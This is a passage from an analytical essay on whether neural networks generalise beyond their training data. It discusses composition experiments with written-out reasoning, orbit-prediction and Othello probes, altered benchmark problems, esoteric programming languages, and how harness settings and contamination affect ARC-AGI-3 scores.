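In the bottom two rows, the order of the operations doesn't matter, and APPLE becomes CCYRN either way. A model that carries out the pair it was trained on instead of the one in the question will therefore write the wrong intermediate string but the right answer. In the top two rows, the models carried out the first step correctly and then apparently continued as in a pair from training. The failure on AA is especially striking because two shifts of 13 places bring every letter back to where it started, so the model only had to copy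 the original string.

Exact-match scoring counts an answer with one wrong letter as a complete failure. The average edit distance, which is 0 for identical text, was only 0.13 for new combinations and rose to 0.30 when the test used an operation absent from training. But the models did not do even part of the second step that the question asked for.

Zhao and colleagues also trained models only on four-letter strings. These models failed on strings of three or five letters, adding or dropping letters to make the length four. This is weaker evidence than Delétang's, because nothing in single-length data indicates that the length can vary. In a further test, random changes to the wording of questions lowered scores, most when they affected the string or the operations. Changes to those parts can also make a question ambiguous, which may explain some of the errors.

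### Small models or too few tasks

Zhao and colleagues conclude that written-out reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from the training distribution. They support this with a bound. If *B* is the largest possible loss, then with probability 1 − δ over *n* training examples,

expected test loss ≤ training loss + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(log(1/δ) / 2*n*).

Here Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions assign to the same set of cases. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. The bound does not explain the failures. The withheld pairs never occurred in training, so Δ is 1 and the bound allows a loss of 2*B*, which is twice the maximum. It would also have held if the models had got every new pair right.

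The pattern was similar across models trained from scratch with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights, a nearly 50,000-fold range. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two ready-made models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, on data of this kind, with similar results. A common objection to such experiments is that the models are too small to tell us about commercial ones, the largest of which probably have far more than 14 billion weights. These results don't suggest that a larger model would behave differently.

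The small number of tasks seems a more serious problem. Two operations make only four pairs, so a model can learn each pair as a separate procedure and treat its name as a single label. Raventós and colleagues found that networks trained on up to about 64 tasks memorised them, while the networks of Abedsoltan and colleagues recombined steps successfully after training on more than a hundred combinations. Zhao's models were trained on at most three combinations. An experiment with ten operations, and 90 of the 100 possible pairs in training, would be a much better test of whether written-out reasoning itself is brittle.

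The models also learned the missing pairs quickly, needing new examples to make up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. That would be 69 examples in a dataset containing every four-letter string once. Zhao and colleagues take this as further evidence that models depend on having seen similar patterns. It could equally be evidence of transfer, because a model that needs only 69 examples of a new task has learned something useful from the old ones. Deciding between these interpretations would require knowing how many examples a model with random weights needs.

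### Good orbits and wrong forces

Tests of this kind look for wrong answers, but a network can also predict almost perfectly and still have learned less than its predictions suggest. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each recorded as the positions of the sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals. On new solar systems, the network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. A planet often moves very little between observations, so a high figure is easy to get, but the network also did much better than a method that repeats the last position.

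The simulated planets moved according to Newton's law of gravitation,

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. To find out whether the network had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to output forces instead of positions. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and the network's forces at the other points were poor.

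They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its outputs. The search found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of systems. In one sample, the force appeared to depend on cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and in another on sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). When the same search was applied to the outputs of a simpler method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

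This test has a possible flaw. The simulated planets are far lighter than their suns and don't attract one another, so a planet's mass has practically no effect on its path. But the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, so nobody could work out the force from the path alone. To deal with this in our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. In the larger experiment, they supplied the force at two points of each test orbit. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search still produced a wrong formula, in which the force was proportional to *m*₁/*e*^*r*. The flaw therefore doesn't seem to explain the finding.

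The network's failure to learn the law of gravitation isn't very surprising, though. Kepler predicted orbits accurately using ellipses, without a law of gravitation. The network's training rewarded only correct positions, whereas Newton could also use evidence from outside astronomy, such as how objects fall on Earth. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 network that did recover the law from orbital data, after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. So the orbits contained enough information for a learner that started with suitable assumptions.

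### What such a probe can establish

Vafa and colleagues used the same idea in a more general test. Suppose a marker starts at the first of five positions in a row, and each move takes it left or right or leaves it in place. The moves "right, right, left" and the single move "right" both end at the second position. A network that tracks the position should treat the two sequences alike in any new task that depends only on position. The researchers therefore gave each position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled sequences, and checked its outputs on other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels.

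One score measures whether sequences that end in the same position get the same output, and the other measures whether sequences that end in different positions get different outputs. For both, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. The researchers also ran the test on networks trained on 20 million games of Othello, a board game played with discs on a 64-square grid. The LSTM in the table below is a type of recurrent network.

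| Network | Five positions: same | Five positions: different | Othello: same | Othello: different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random start | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, random start | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Pretraining helped the LSTM a lot with the five positions. But although about 90% of the moves to which the transformer trained on millions of Othello games gave the highest probability were legal, it did no better than a transformer with random weights on sequences leading to the same board, and worse on sequences leading to different boards.

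The networks seem to have learned what predicting moves required and little more. In the row of five positions, the middle three allow the same moves, so a network that only has to predict legal moves can often treat them alike. Many Othello boards also have the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the boards they produced were often wrong but had exactly the right legal moves.

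A low score on this probe shows how a network extrapolates after a particular kind of fine-tuning on a small amount of data, but the network may still contain the relevant information. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained small additional networks to read the Othello board from a transformer's internal activations, with considerable success. Such information can be present but have little influence on how the network learns new tasks.

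The probe also needs a theory to test against. Researchers can check whether a network behaves as if it used Newton's law or the Othello board, but if it doesn't, they have to guess at the alternatives one by one. The scores are still useful, because networks that scored higher were also better at learning to answer new questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. For a network trained on narrow data, that ability is closer to what we want to measure than its accuracy on the next move.

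### Altering a familiar problem

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't choose what to withhold from training. Instead, they can alter a familiar problem in a way that shouldn't matter to anyone who understands it. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues did this with school maths questions. They changed the names and numbers, and in some versions added an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis. The remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Those models are now old, and the result is weak evidence about current ones.

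If a model does well on the original version of a test and badly on an altered version, it probably relied on recall or superficial patterns. Equal scores are harder to interpret, because a developer can train a model on altered versions too.

A model can also score lower for reasons unrelated to generalisation. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, in which models' accuracy on puzzles collapsed once the puzzles reached a certain complexity. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which requires a model to write out 32,767 moves for 15 discs. Critics replied that the models didn't have enough room to write that much, and that some of the experiment's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Even a model that fully understood the rule would have failed in those cases.

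### Unfamiliar programming languages

Another approach is to keep the problem the same and change the programming language. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) tested models on simple algorithms in rarely used languages such as Brainfuck and Befunge. Models that could write the same algorithms in common languages did badly. If a model's ability to sort a list didn't depend on the language, it should only need to learn the new notation.

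Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single character, and works on a row of cells that contain numbers. To add the current cell to the next one, you write

```
[->+<]
```

As long as the current cell isn't zero, this code subtracts 1 from it, moves right, adds 1, and moves back left. If the cells contain 3 and 4, they end up containing 0 and 7. The language is Turing complete, like Python.

The paper attributes this to next-token prediction, which it says ties reasoning too closely to the text in which the model learned it. It proposes starting with reinforcement learning on artificial tasks and adding language later. This resembles abstract pretraining, except that the model learns from rewards instead of by predicting sequences.

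But failure in Brainfuck doesn't prove that a model can't transfer an algorithm. Good Python programmers also find Brainfuck hard to use, because even a short task takes a long string of symbols and one mistake can break the program. A fairer test would use an invented language that is as convenient as Python but has different words and grammar. Researchers would put a manual in the prompt and give the same manual to human programmers. If the models failed where the programmers succeeded, the difficulty of the language couldn't explain the failure.

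### Games without instructions

A test can also use puzzles that nobody has seen before. ARC Prize released its third set of such puzzles, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of simple turn-based games whose rules and goals players have to discover by trial and error. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games without instructions.

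The score depends on the number of actions a player needs. For each level, ARC Prize takes the second-best of ten people who were playing for the first time and calculates

(human actions / model actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. A model that completes every level with twice as many actions as the human therefore scores 25%, not 100%. Later levels count for more. The scores can't be read as the share of games solved, and a score below 1% doesn't mean that a model failed to make any progress.

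*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates this efficiency with learning efficiency. This considerably simplifies Chollet's definition of intelligence, which divides by all of a system's prior knowledge and experience. The test counts the actions in the game but not the trillions of words a model may have been trained on beforehand, which matter more than the actions when asking whether narrow data can produce broad generality.

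The scores rose very quickly:

| Time | Model | Software | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Standard | 0.37% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

After ARC Prize rescored the March results in April, the best score at the release of ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Scores did not rise steadily at first. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, also by ARC Prize, reports scores of only 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models.

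### The software around the model

The last two rows of the table show the same model with different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and determines how much of its earlier work it can still use. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model keep notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses conversations before they become too long.

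This matters a great deal in a game whose rules the player has to discover. If a model works out on its tenth move that red squares open doors, but that reasoning disappears and the notes don't mention the doors, the model has to discover the rule again. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. In the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% there with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

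The company had already made this argument for an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. With preserved reasoning and condensed conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports an overall score of 38.3% with these settings, compared with 7.8% officially. This is nearly a fivefold increase rather than the threefold increase in OpenAI's title, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

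According to the same article, Chollet responded by distinguishing harnesses that contain knowledge about the test from general settings that any customer can use. He accepts the general settings as long as they are reported with the results, along with the cost. This distinction seems right. The Provider Adapter preserves what the model has worked out but, as ARC Prize describes it, doesn't supply the rules of any game, whereas a harness built for a particular game can. In tests with Duke University, The Decoder reports, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the people who built the harness had done the generalising.

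Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress. TNW notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large rise, and better memory in the software can't explain it.

### Practice on similar puzzles

A high score can also come from contamination, where test questions or close copies of them were in the training data. If a model recalls the answers to 10% of the questions and can work out 40% of the rest, it scores 46%, and outsiders can't tell how much of that came from recall. ARC Prize therefore keeps the games for its official scores unpublished. It calls them semi-private because testing a commercial model involves sending the games to the company that runs it.

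Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't stop developers from playing the public demonstration games, inventing thousands more in the same style, and rewarding a model for solving them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, acknowledges that ARC Prize's two earlier puzzle sets became vulnerable as developers extended their training data to target them. By July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first set and 90.4% on the second.

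The same suspicion arose about Opus 5's jump to 30.2% on the third. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better logical reasoning and noted that the model translated some games into algebra. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

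Stating rules before the first move is a strong sign of experience with similar games, because the model had no evidence from this one yet. Ning considers the pattern consistent with training on data from the genre. But Witness is one person's collection and can't show what training data Anthropic used. Some of the experience could have come from ordinary descriptions of video games on the web.

A model that can learn any game of a certain style in a few moves has generalised, even if it trained on similar games, because each game has its own rules. How far it has generalised depends on how similar its training data was. On Chollet's scale, the skill might show local generalisation if the developer trained the model on thousands of very similar games, or something much broader if the model had never trained on interactive puzzles. In the spherical-cap experiment, researchers knew the exact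 angle between each test task and the nearest training task, but for a commercial model not even the approximate distance is public, so the extent of its generalisation is hard to judge.

ARC Prize's own account of Astra says that the model represented the games as logical rules, invented a shorthand for planning, and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that Astra does more than look up stored solutions. But again, we can't tell from it whether the model learned the method from a few thousand artificial games, from mathematics and programming, or from its training as a whole.

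### A general model and a narrow one

Even if Astra had never trained on a puzzle, its score would be evidence about training on broad data. The result counts against the view that neural networks can't learn unfamiliar games at all. So does the speed of the change, since someone who took the 0.50% score in March as a fundamental limit would have been wrong within months. But when a network succeeds after training on nearly everything, its success can't show how much of that training it needed.

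A developer could test the limits of a model's generalisation by training the same model again without puzzles, games or code, and testing both versions with the same harness. O'Brien and colleagues did something like this when they removed one branch of biology from the training data. Running the experiment at the scale of a leading commercial model would be very expensive, so the evidence will probably have to come from smaller models.

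A narrow network can do well on a test meant for general ones. In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a network with only 7 million weights on ARC puzzles. It had no training in language or chess. She made extra training puzzles by rotating the originals and swapping their colours, and she included the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not the test answers. The network solved 45% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, more than several large language models of the time, and 8% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.
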